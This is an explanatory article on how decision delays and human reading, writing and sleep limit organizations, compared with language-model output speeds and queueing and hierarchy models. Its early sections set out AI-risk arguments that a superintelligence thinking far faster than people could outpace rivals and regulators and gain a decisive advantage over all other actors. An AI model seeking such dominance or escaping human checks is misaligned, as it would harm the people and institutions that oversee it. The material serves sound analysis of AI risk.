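# How decision delays and human working speed limit organizations, and whether faster AI would remove the limit

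## The claim that organizations can do a great deal but react slowly

Companies, armies and government departments can do far more mental work than any one person. Boeing's engineers together design an airliner that none of them could design alone. But these organizations can take weeks or months to notice a change, agree on a response and act on it, because the people in them must read, write, meet, approve and sleep. Decision latency is the time from an event to an organization's committed response. Management researchers, economists and military historians study these delays. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) took up the subject more recently, through an argument about corporations.

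The argument starts from the idea that organized groups of people are already superintelligences, meaning minds or systems far more capable than any person. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* made this claim in 2013. The science fiction writer Charles Stross, in his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain let anyone register a company for a fee. Mishra (2025) builds on the talk in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*. MacIver (2018), in *How to build a superintelligence*, counted any group of people that reasons together as a superintelligence, which would mean that humanity has been able to build them for about 100,000 years. DeWitt, in *The other superintelligence*, argues that human collectives are already in control, since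 laws bind individuals in ways that they do not bind countries.

If that is right, it seems to follow that superintelligent AI need not take over the world, since corporations have not. Katja Grace gives a careful version of this argument in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The usual case for worry says that advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably conflict with human ones, and that such capable systems could take control of the future. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that most of the steps still work. But people do not generally regard corporations as a threat to human survival, so the usual case seems to prove too much. Grace considers the possible replies that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, that they are not smart enough, or that they are not coherent enough. Grace adds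 that anyone who relies on such a difference has to write it into the original argument.

Grace does not list speed among the differences, but it may be one, and it deserves a closer look than the analogy itself, which settles little. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies to an essay in which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang likened fears of AI to runaway capitalism. It points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, yet nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. The important questions are which features keep corporations in check and whether a fast AI would share them.

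### Latency and throughput

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, answers the corporate analogy by saying that firms are somewhat superhuman in some respects and below human level in others. He describes speed using two terms from computer networking. Throughput is how much work a system completes in a given time, however long each item takes, and latency is how long a single item takes.

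Miles compares a corporation to a disk sent by post, which delivers nothing for days and then a large file all at once. Over a dial-up internet line, the first part of the file would arrive almost immediately, but the rest would come slowly. The disk has higher latency than the line but also much higher throughput. A one-terabyte disk that takes two days to arrive averages about 46 million bits per second, some 800 times the rate of an old 56-kilobit modem.

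Corporations can do a great deal but react slowly because only some work can be divided. Parallel work is work that many people or machines can do at once. Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each and then adding the ten totals. Serial work consists of steps that must follow one another, so adding people does not shorten it. Miles gives the example of a simulation covering a thousand seconds, where nobody can start on second 100 until second 99 is finished. Most real tasks mix the two, and even adding the list of numbers has a last step that must wait for the others.

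The advantage of groups on parallel work is well supported. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Morford and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to a collective's ability to take in, remember and process more information and to act in more ways. The paper also notes that having separate parts creates coordination problems. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects experiments comparing small groups with individuals, and the groups mostly did better. They solved mazes faster and with fewer false moves, for example. Larger groups did not always do better than smaller ones, though. In a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust, groups of four did no better than pairs on puzzles similar to twenty questions. None of these groups had departments or an approval chain (a sequence of people who must each consent before an action goes ahead),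 so the experiments are better evidence about pooling knowledge than about the delays of a large organization.

Miles's rule for latency, that a system cannot be quicker than its slowest component, is too strong, because a response need not pass through every component. Katja Grace's reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* (2014) give a counterexample. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as any individual could defend their own gum. The company contributed the procedure and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years to work out. A firm can therefore react fast to whatever it has foreseen. When it meets something new and needs the judgement of several people in turn, their delays add up. If five managers must sign a document and each leaves it for a day, approval takes five days, even though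 each needs only ten minutes to read it. Queueing theory has formulas for how such waits grow as people get busier.

### The decision loop

An organization usually has to reassess and respond more than once, because a rival answers its first response or that response fails. A decision loop is this repeated cycle of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the result. John Boyd, a United States Air Force colonel, developed the best-known version in the early 1970s. Its steps are observe, orient, decide and act, and he used it to explain how an agile opponent can beat a stronger one.

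A side that completes its loop in a day gets seven rounds of feedback in the time a side with a weekly loop gets one. The slower side also acts on what it saw a week ago, and the faster side may have moved several times since. Doing more work in each loop does not make up for this. If a staff doubles the number of reports it writes each week but still meets on Fridays to decide, its loop still takes a week.

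Shortening a decision loop helps more when the surroundings change quickly. If the situation changes only once a year, a weekly loop and a daily one will usually lead to the same action in time. If a loop runs faster than results arrive, the extra rounds add no new information.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which help show what a corporation has and what it lacks. Chen (2023) quotes the definitions in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a computer emulation of a human brain running at ten thousand times biological speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Ten thousand is the speed ratio in this example, the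 number of times faster an AI does a piece of thinking than a person would.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. It does best on problems that split into parts that different members can work on at the same time, and whose results they can check independently. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, somewhat as humans are smarter than other animals.

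Of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, firms come closest to the collective one, but they fall short because he reserved the term for systems much more powerful than today's human groups. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives examples of what firms can and cannot do. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at a second per move. Ten thousand average physicists probably would not have invented general relativity in Einstein's place either, though that is a shortfall in quality rather than speed.

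Grace compares the collective and speed forms on a small task, finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. The collective also has more communication overhead. Grace concludes that a comparable speed-based system should do at least as well at anything a collective can do. Grace considers one counterexample, the variety of knowledge in a group, but discounts it, arguing that a single fast mind could take up varied approaches one after another.

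Better organization can speed up tasks like Miles's simulation by removing waiting between steps and finding steps that never needed to be in sequence, but each remaining step still takes as long as a person takes to do it. One reader who commented on the AISafety.info article saw no reason why sufficiently clever organization of human-level minds could not produce even speed superintelligence, but for these tasks the time a person needs for each step is a reason.

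### Slowness as a reason corporations stay under control

Miles argues that corporations get a lot of thinking done but react slowly, and that this slowness is a big part of why they are relatively controllable, because even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. A software superintelligence could combine superhuman throughput with superhumanly short latency, and people have never had to deal with a general intelligence that had both. Miles cites no cases or measurements to support this argument.

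Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. It first observes that speed does not parallelize, so a company with a hundred thousand employees has no basic speed advantage over any one of them. The company must also deal with other corporations of the same size, larger alliances, governments, the public, and trading partners it cannot do without. All of these consist of humans who are at least as intelligent and think at the same speed, so someone able to object can keep pace with whatever the company tries.

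Miles stresses that firms are slow, while Arbital stresses that everyone is equally slow. Arbital's version is more exact, because other parties' protection depends on how fast the firm is relative to them. A company that takes a month to act is still hard to restrain if its regulator takes a year. AI that sped up companies, regulators and rivals alike would therefore leave the balance roughly where it was, and the danger Miles describes arises when one party speeds up alone. Arbital adds that fast AI would change what a lead in calendar time means. If one AI project is two months ahead of the next and its system thinks ten thousand times faster than a person, the system could do more than 1,600 years' worth of human thinking in those two months. Whether an AI could turn that thinking into power is contested. *Superintelligence 6*, a later instalment of the same reading group, reports an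 objection from the writer Kevin Kelly that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it up.

Corporations are also hard to use as evidence about speed because they differ from the imagined AI in many other ways, and Arbital lists many of them. Employees would balk at a plan to kill everyone, themselves included. A chief executive who breaks the law for the company may go to prison, while most of the gain goes to other people. Corporate strategy is often worse than what the cleverest employee would come up with alone. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked its strongest Go player to represent it, but it would not have played far above that player's level. Any of these differences might explain why no corporation has overpowered the rest, so the fact that none has doesn't show how much slowness contributed.

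### The view that organizations are already superhuman and improving

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the picture of the firm as a slow crowd and counts an organization's computers as part of the organization. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk, had objected that no organization beats the best human, or even the median one, at everything humans do, and that the brains inside an organization can be no bigger than skulls allow. The post replies that only the skills relevant to an organization's goals should count (an oil company need not compose music), and that organizations also think with warehouses of machines. Organizations that can raise money can buy more computing power and pay for AI research. On this view, many of them are already more intelligent than humans and are working to become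 more so.

Arbital disagrees with the post about whether companies can improve themselves. It argues that very few corporations have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. Attempts to make a company think better tend to add rules that slow it down, and the company cannot change the basic workings of the human brains that do most of its thinking. This argument is persuasive for firms made up of people, but it does not refute the post's main point, because machines can replace some of what those brains do.

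Readers of the post disagreed about whether growth undermines organizations. One said that organizations suffer severe diminishing returns as they grow, and another retorted that they rule the world anyway. A third described databases spread over very large numbers of machines, in which the number of steps needed to find an item rises only with the logarithm of the amount stored, so the system can grow enormously and still answer quickly. This example suggests that large size does not have to cause long delays, and that delays depend a great deal on what the parts are and how much they must consult one another.

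The two camps are describing different things. Miles describes an organization of people, leaving out the AI systems that corporations use to keep the comparison simple, while the LessWrong post describes people together with their machines. An organization that includes machines can respond to some events at machine speed and to others only after a committee has met. The more decisions it hands to software, the less Miles's description fits it.

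### Three claims to test

The claim that organizations can do a great deal but react slowly contains three separate claims, which call for different evidence.

1. **Human speed limits organizations.** Delay could have other sources, such as construction times, legal notice periods, deliberate caution, or managers who gain by waiting. If human speed is the limit, decisions should come sooner when messages travel faster or when machines take over the reading and writing. If a file spends most of its life in a queue for one person's signature, faster drafting will change little.
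2. **The limit affects how well organizations do.** Quick decisions may be worse decisions, and successful firms may be quick because success pays for good staff and good systems. A simple correlation between speed and profit would leave both possibilities open. Better evidence would come from cases in which something outside an organization's control changed its speed.
3. **The limit gives others time to respond.** The reaction window is the time others have to notice a move and counter it before its effects become irreversible. For slowness to act as a check, rivals and governments must actually use that window, and must fail more often when it shrinks. If secrecy, money or law decides most contests, an actor that thought much faster than the rest would gain less than Miles and Arbital suppose. If timing decides them, speed might be enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's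 term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all the others.

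## Measurements of human reading, writing and waking hours, compared with AI output

Before an organization can respond to a report, someone has to write it and someone else has to read it. Psychologists have timed both activities for more than a century. Their measurements give the minimum time one person needs to write or read a document, excluding any time it sits waiting, and a baseline for comparing human speed with AI speed.

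### Reading

Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, and fiction at about 260, because fiction uses shorter words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) calculated these averages from 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Reading aloud is slower, averaging 183 words a minute across 77 studies.

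Brysbaert drew his studies from 2,026 search results and from references in the papers he kept. He included studies in which at least ten healthy native speakers, aged 17 to 60, read ordinary text for understanding or pleasure, and excluded proofreading, studying for facts, and experiments that showed one word at a time. He gave every study equal weight, but weighting them by number of participants would have raised the average only to 242 words a minute. A bigger concern is that most participants were university students. In one study that tested both groups, students read 248 words a minute and people from the wider community read 218. Because the average excludes reading to study a text, a manager who studies a contract before signing it probably reads more slowly than these participants did.

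Textbooks long gave 300 words a minute as the normal reading rate. Brysbaert traces the number to easy texts and unusual readers. In 1901 the psychologist Edmund Huey timed twenty students on pages from an interesting novel and got 321 to 355. A widely used test from the first half of the twentieth century gave about 309 with paragraphs at primary-school level, while a similar test with college-level paragraphs gave 212. In an influential 1978 table by Keith Rayner, who studied eye movements, ten readers averaged 308, but they seem to have been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Larger samples that Rayner helped to test in the same period read 190 to 265 words a minute.

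Training cannot raise these speeds far. The eye takes in about seven or eight letters each time it stops on a line, and it stops four or five times a second. A 2016 review by Rayner and colleagues concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Better displays would not remove the limit either, because it seems to lie in how people process language. *A Lingering Question Addressed* (Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues, 2021) compared reading with listening in the same people, who read silently at 269 words a minute on average. They understood recorded speech as well at 270 words a minute as at slower rates, but their comprehension dropped steeply at 315.

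### Typing and speaking

Most people type far more slowly than they read. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a typing-test website to memorize English sentences one at a time and type each one as quickly and accurately as they could. The 168,960 people whose results they analysed averaged about 52 words a minute. The fastest tenth typed above 78 words a minute and the slowest tenth below 26.

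The sample is very large but not typical of office workers. Three quarters of the participants were between 11 and 30, and they came to the site to test or improve their typing. Because participants copied text, the test also leaves out the time a writer spends deciding what to say. The figure of 52 words per minute is therefore better evidence of typing speed than of how long a memo takes to write.

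People speak faster than they write. Yuan, Liberman and Cieri (2006), in *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation*, found that the two people in a telephone call spoke a combined average of 196 words a minute across 2,438 English conversations. In other collections of calls, the rate was 193 between strangers and 214 among friends and relatives. With silences excluded, the average rose to 236, almost exactly Brysbaert's reading speed.

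The 196 words are the total for the whole conversation, so each speaker contributes about half. Only one person can usefully talk at a time, so a meeting of ten gets through roughly as many words as a meeting of two, and each person says a fifth as much. Ten people can read a memo at once, but they can't question its author as they read, and a question sent by email may not be answered until the next day.

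### The estimate of ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, put typing, speaking and many other activities on a single scale. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the amount a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their calculation for typing uses an expert who copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter:

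2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

An average typist in the study by Dhakal and colleagues would reach only about 4 bits a second. Rates are also low in tasks that need little work from the hands, so slow fingers do not explain the limit. Some competitors memorize a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorizing one takes in 65 bits. One record holder did it in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Another record holder memorized the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times more than behaviour uses.

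Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Their table ranges from about 5 bits a second for pressing the right button in a laboratory test to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. Some of the spread comes from how researchers count bits. The table gives 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages, but *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates 13 for conversational English. The lower figure accounts for context, which makes the next word less surprising to someone who has followed the conversation.

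The number also depends on what counts as a different action. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can eliminate each second. Pressing a different key changes the outcome, but pressing the same key harder does not, so Zheng and Meister ignore the force of each keystroke. Two neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, object that this approach misses most of what the nervous system does. In their view, as reported in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei nevertheless called the finding on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines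 a new study* (2025).

The objection matters for athletes and robots but not much for organizations, whose members mostly read, talk and deliberate. Zheng and Meister's claim that people think serially matters more for organizations. Someone with two competing tasks has to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between senses and behaviour would be smaller if a person could pursue a thousand trains of thought at once.

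Zheng and Meister also predict that brain implants would not help, because someone with an implant would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second and might as well use a telephone. This prediction is less certain than the measurements. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that the measurements all come from people who used their own bodies and ordinary interfaces.

The estimate cannot show how long a decision should take. A board's yes or no to a merger carries at most one bit, even after months of analysis. The rate describes how fast people can take in the analysis and express their conclusions, not how good those conclusions are.

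### Sleep and the working week

People keep up these speeds for only part of the week. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the week's 168 hours, and eight hours of sleep a night take up another third. If unexpected events arrive at random times, an organization whose staff all work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, will be closed for most of them, and the average wait until someone is at a desk is about 15 hours, mainly because of weekends. Night shifts and on-call rotas cut this wait, but the person on duty may not have the authority to decide. Meetings also take up part of the working day.

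People can stay awake through an emergency, but their decisions suffer. In *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999), Yvonne Harrison and James Horne had ten trained volunteers play a marketing game that required them to revise their plans as new information arrived. After 32 to 36 hours without sleep, the volunteers stuck to plans that had stopped working and struggled to grasp how the situation had changed, although their scores on a test of critical reasoning held up. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a tired executive might understand a briefing but fail to change plans in response.

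The effects of milder sleep loss also accumulate. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. By the end, those limited to six hours or less had lapses in attention and working memory as bad as those after one or two nights without sleep, and they were largely unaware of it. The study used laboratory tests rather than business decisions, but the results suggest that an organization cannot extend its hours for long by asking the same people to sleep less.

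### How fast language models write

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Most models produce one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so they write a single answer in sequence, as a person does, but take each step much faster.

In May 2026 the chipmaker Cerebras announced that it was running Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at almost a thousand tokens a second. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second. That is about 44,000 words a minute, about 185 times the speed at which people read non-fiction and more than 850 times the average typing speed.

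The speed came mostly from the hardware. The median cloud provider ran the same model at about 43 tokens a second, 23 times slower. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Providers usually spread such a model over many graphics chips, and data must travel between them at every step. Cerebras builds chips the size of a dinner plate with fast memory on the chip itself, so most of the data travels a shorter distance. Even so, Cerebras needs about 20 of its systems to hold the model.

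Leading companies' models usually run at a few hundred tokens a second or less. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a June 2026 ranking based on Artificial Analysis data, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens a second, xAI's Grok 4.3 at 212 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex at 195. Inception's Mercury 2 came first with 1,075. The Mercury models use diffusion, a method that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, produces 78 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

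Some developers report higher speeds for smaller models. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model speeds, recorded OpenAI's figure of over 1,200 tokens a second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a cut-down coding model, and a figure of 17,000 from the hardware startup Taalas, which built a chip for one small model from 2024. When he asked both Codex-Spark and the regular GPT-5.3 Codex to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the slower regular model drew a much better one. Faster versions can also be more expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster.

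The fastest models are still not the most capable ones. An autumn 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 highest for output speed, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 highest for intelligence. A company that wants the best judgement therefore cannot assume it will also get the highest advertised speed.

### A 10,000-word report

The table shows how long a person would take to read or copy a 10,000-word report, and how long three models would take to write that many words at the speeds above.

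| Task | Speed | Time for 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Person reads it silently | 238 words a minute | 42 minutes |
| Person reads it aloud | 183 words a minute | 55 minutes |
| Person types it from a finished draft | 50 words a minute | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 writes it | 78 tokens a second | 2 minutes 51 seconds |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash writes it | 222 tokens a second | 1 minute |
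| Kimi K2.6 writes it on Cerebras hardware | 981 tokens a second | 14 seconds |

The typing time is a slight underestimate. Researchers count every five characters, including spaces, as a word, but an ordinary English word with its space takes up about six. With this correction, the job takes about four hours.

On these figures, the fastest model in the table writes about 880 times as fast as a person types. Writing and reading the report takes just over four hours if one person types it and another reads it, and about 42 minutes, nearly all of it reading, if Kimi K2.6 writes it and a person reads it. The whole process is therefore only about six times faster. To speed it up further, the organization would have to let people read a summary instead, or let software act on the report without a human reader.

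### Why output speed is not thinking speed

Tokens per second measure how fast a model produces text once it has started, but a useful answer usually takes longer than that speed implies. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, which the user may never see. Artificial Analysis also timed Kimi K2.6 on a typical coding request, with 10,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer. At 981 tokens a second, the answer alone would take half a second, but the full response took 5.6 seconds because the model also had to process the request and reason about it. The same request took 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service. If the 10,000-word report needed extra work in the same proportion, it would take about two and a half minutes instead of 14 seconds.

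More reasoning tends to improve answers but takes longer, so users often have to choose between speed and quality even within a single model. A later edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* compares models by minutes per task and by the time until the answer begins. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked highest on intelligence at its highest reasoning-effort settings. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra had the shortest times per task, at their lowest settings.

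The human figures leave out thinking too. A typist copying a finished text does not have to work out what it should say, while the author of a 10,000-word report might spend weeks on research. The ratio of 880 therefore compares transcription speeds, and the ratio for a whole piece of intellectual work could be higher or lower.

Models working as agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, also have to wait for that software. If a program's tests take ten minutes to run, they take that long whether the code was written in 14 seconds or three hours. An agent that needs a reply from a supplier or a signature from a manager has to wait for that person to respond. AI systems can run day and night, but they can run short of computing capacity. James Wang, the director of product marketing at Cerebras, told VentureBeat that an application he was running on Anthropic's service failed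 over a weekend because the service had run out of capacity. Wang was selling a competing service, but he said that Cerebras was short of capacity too.

Errors can add more time than any of this. Suppose half of a model's reports are unusable, and a person has to read each report in full to tell whether it is usable. Getting one usable report then takes two drafts on average, which together take 28 seconds to write and 84 minutes to read. A second model could check the drafts much faster, but that would save the 84 minutes only if the organization were willing to rely on the check.

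## Mathematical models of delay in groups

When a fast model writes a 10,000-word report hundreds of times faster than before and a person then reads it, the whole job gets only about six times faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, explains the gap. Other models cover how long a file waits for a busy person and how long a group needs to combine what its members know. These models are useful for working out what faster AI could change, as long as their assumptions roughly fit the organization.

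### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains, because part of the work has to run in sequence. The same arithmetic applies to an office. If a share f of a process's total time goes to steps that a new tool does s times faster, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

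1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In a ten-day process with eight days of research and drafting and two days of meetings and signatures, the fraction of time that AI can speed up, f, is 0.8. AI that does the research and drafting 50 times faster cuts those eight days to 0.16. The whole process then takes 2.16 days, which is 4.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the two days of meetings and signatures, so the process can never become more than five times faster.

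| Share of time sped up | Gain at 10 times the speed | Gain at 50 times | Gain at 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 91 | 100 |

In the ten-day example, human steps take 93% of the time once the AI is in place. Doubling the AI's speed again would save 0.08 days, while cutting the meetings from two days to one would save a day and raise the overall speedup to 8.6 times. An organization with fast AI therefore has a strong reason to trim its human steps next, but those may be the steps where someone would have caught a mistake.

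The share f is a share of elapsed time, not of hours of labour. If a file needs eight hours of drafting but takes 80 working hours to get through the organization, drafting is a tenth of the time, so instant drafting would make the process only about 1.1 times as fast. People may also use a faster tool to do more work. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that users of more powerful computers tend to run bigger problems. A firm might likewise ask for ten analyses instead of one, which would raise its throughput but leave its decision latency about the same.

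### Queues in an approval chain

Amdahl's law treats the two days of meetings and signatures as fixed. Some of that time may be waiting, though, and waits depend on how busy people are. The simplest queueing model has one approver who takes requests in order of arrival. Requests come in at random, and the time each one needs varies at random around an average of S hours. If the approver's utilization (the share of working time already taken up) is u, the average time from a request's arrival to its return is

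S / (1 − u)

The formula follows from a short argument. Call the average time T, and let a requests arrive each hour. At any moment there are then a × T requests on the desk, just as a shop with 30 customers an hour who each stay ten minutes has five customers inside. A new request has to wait for all of these, at S hours each, and then needs S hours of its own, so T = aTS + S. Since a × S is the utilization u, this rearranges to T = S / (1 − u). (With the kind of random variation the model assumes, even a half-finished request needs another S hours on average.)

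An approver who needs one hour per request and is busy 90% of the time takes ten hours on average to return a request, which spends nine of those hours waiting. Five such approvers in a row take 50 working hours, more than six eight-hour days, to do five hours of work. If about 6% more requests arrive, each approver is busy 95% of the time, and the average time doubles to 20 hours per approver and 100 hours for the chain. If each approver were busy 50% of the time, the chain would take ten hours.

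Delays grow steeply as an approver gets busier because idle time cannot be saved up. An idle hour on Monday does not help when six requests arrive together on Tuesday, and an approver with only 5% of the week free takes a long time to clear a backlog. At full utilization, the queue grows without limit.

Faster handling can therefore help far more here than Amdahl's law would suggest. If software halves the time each request needs and no more requests arrive, each approver is busy 45% of the time and returns a request in 0.9 hours instead of ten. Five approvals in a row then take 4.5 hours instead of 50, so doubling the handling speed makes the whole sequence about eleven times faster. But if AI doubles the number of requests and the approvers work no faster, the first approver receives 1.8 hours of work for every working hour and falls 32 requests behind in a 40-hour week. Similarly, AI left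 reviewers at one software company with more code than they could handle.

An organization can also shorten waits without anyone working faster. If every request took exactly one hour to handle, the average turnaround would fall from ten hours to 5.5. If instead two approvers shared one queue and either could sign, the average would be 5.3 hours at the same 90% utilization. A rare urgent request that goes to the front of the queue waits only for the request already being handled, so it comes back in about 1.9 hours. This may be why an organization that takes weeks over routine matters can act within a day in a crisis, but giving urgent requests priority works only while there are few of them.

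The formula gives the average delay over a long period of steady demand. When requests pile up, real approvers may skim them or work late. Either would make delays grow less steeply than the model predicts, but skimming would also make the approvals less valuable.

### Combining many reports

Approval chains delay decisions, and so does the need to combine facts spread across many people. A retailer, for example, may have to add up demand from a thousand shops before it sets production. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modeled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He measured an organization's efficiency by the number of processors it needs and the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

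In Radner's model, a manager takes one step to read a number, either a raw report or a colleague's subtotal, and add it to a running total. Sending a subtotal takes no time. *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995) works through the case of eight reports. One manager needs eight steps. Two managers read four reports each, and then one reads the other's subtotal, for a total of five steps. Four managers read two reports each, merge their subtotals in pairs, and then merge the two results, for a total of four steps. Whenever the reports divide evenly, the delay is the number of reports per manager plus the number of rounds of merging.

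| Managers sharing 1,000 reports | Reports each | Rounds of merging | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| 500 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The first 99 helpers cut the delay by 983 steps, but the next 400 cut it by only six more, to eleven steps, and further hiring cannot reduce it below that. In the last step, one manager reads a colleague's subtotal and combines it with their own. Each of those two subtotals can cover no more reports than a group could process in the earlier steps, so one extra step can at most double the number of reports. The minimum delay for n reports is therefore 1 + log₂ n steps, rounded up, where log₂ n is the number of times n must be halved to reach one. A formula in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty* (Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt, 2001) implies the same limit, with eleven steps for 1,024 reports.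 The delay would barely fall even if communication took no time. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) describes an idealized computer whose processors all share one memory, and it would still need ten steps for 1,000 items.

Faster workers do not face this limit, because their speed shortens every step. If a step takes a day, 500 people need eleven days, while a team working 50 times faster would need about five hours, counting a day as 24 hours. A single reader working 100 times faster than a person could replace all 500 people, finishing the 1,000 reports in ten days with no merging. For this kind of task, adding people cannot fully make up for slower work.

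In the fastest arrangement, all the managers, including the one at the top, read raw reports, and the top manager then takes subtotals from people of several different ranks. Radner noted that AT&T called this unusual structure "skip-level reporting", but that it did not seem to be widespread. In an ordinary pyramid, where only the bottom rank reads raw reports and everyone above has two subordinates, eight reports take six steps instead of four. Cukrowski suggests that firms prefer pyramids because managers disagree. When managers are choosing the best project and have different ideas of what the firm wants, an even pyramid keeps the expected error lowest, while the faster structure gives some people's opinions more weight.

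Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont offer another reason, that firms may care more about throughput than delay. Garicano and Prat's survey *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (2011) compares the approaches on batches of four reports. One manager working alone takes four periods per batch. Radner's arrangement, with two managers, finishes a batch in three periods and can start a new one every three. A pyramid of three managers takes four periods but can start a new batch every two. The pyramid doubles the throughput of a single manager without reducing latency, which is close to Robert Miles's description of the corporation.

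In *The Firm as a Communication Network*, Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) also allow managers to become quicker by specializing in one type of information. Working in a group is then worthwhile when specialization saves more time than communication takes, and managers hand tasks to subordinates only when they are overloaded. In this model, a manager made much faster by AI would need subordinates less.

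### Decisions based on old information

Delay would do little harm if nothing changed while the managers were adding up. Meagher and colleagues calculate the trade-off for a firm that wants to estimate a shifting quantity, such as demand. More reports average out more of the error in each one, but the quantity moves while managers combine them. In the simplest version, with free managers and instant communication, the average squared error is

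(error variance of one report) / n + (variance of the change per period) × log₂ n

If the error variance is 1 and the change per period has a variance of 0.1, one report gives an error of 1, and eight reports give the lowest possible error, 0.425. A thousand reports give 1.001, slightly worse than one. If the variance of the change is only 0.01, the best number of reports is 64. If it is above 0.5, the firm should act on a single fresh report. When managers cost money, the best staff size is largest in moderately changeable environments and small in both very stable ones, where there is little new to learn, and very turbulent ones.

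Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, call the general principle the "iron law of delay". However many people help, a single decision can use only a limited amount of information less than a day old, a somewhat larger amount less than two days old, and so on. In their example, a thousand independent firms each want to pick the better of two projects. If comparing two projects takes one period, all the firms can finish in one period. If the firms merge, headquarters may choose better projects by picking the best 1,000 of all 2,000, but this takes at least ten periods.

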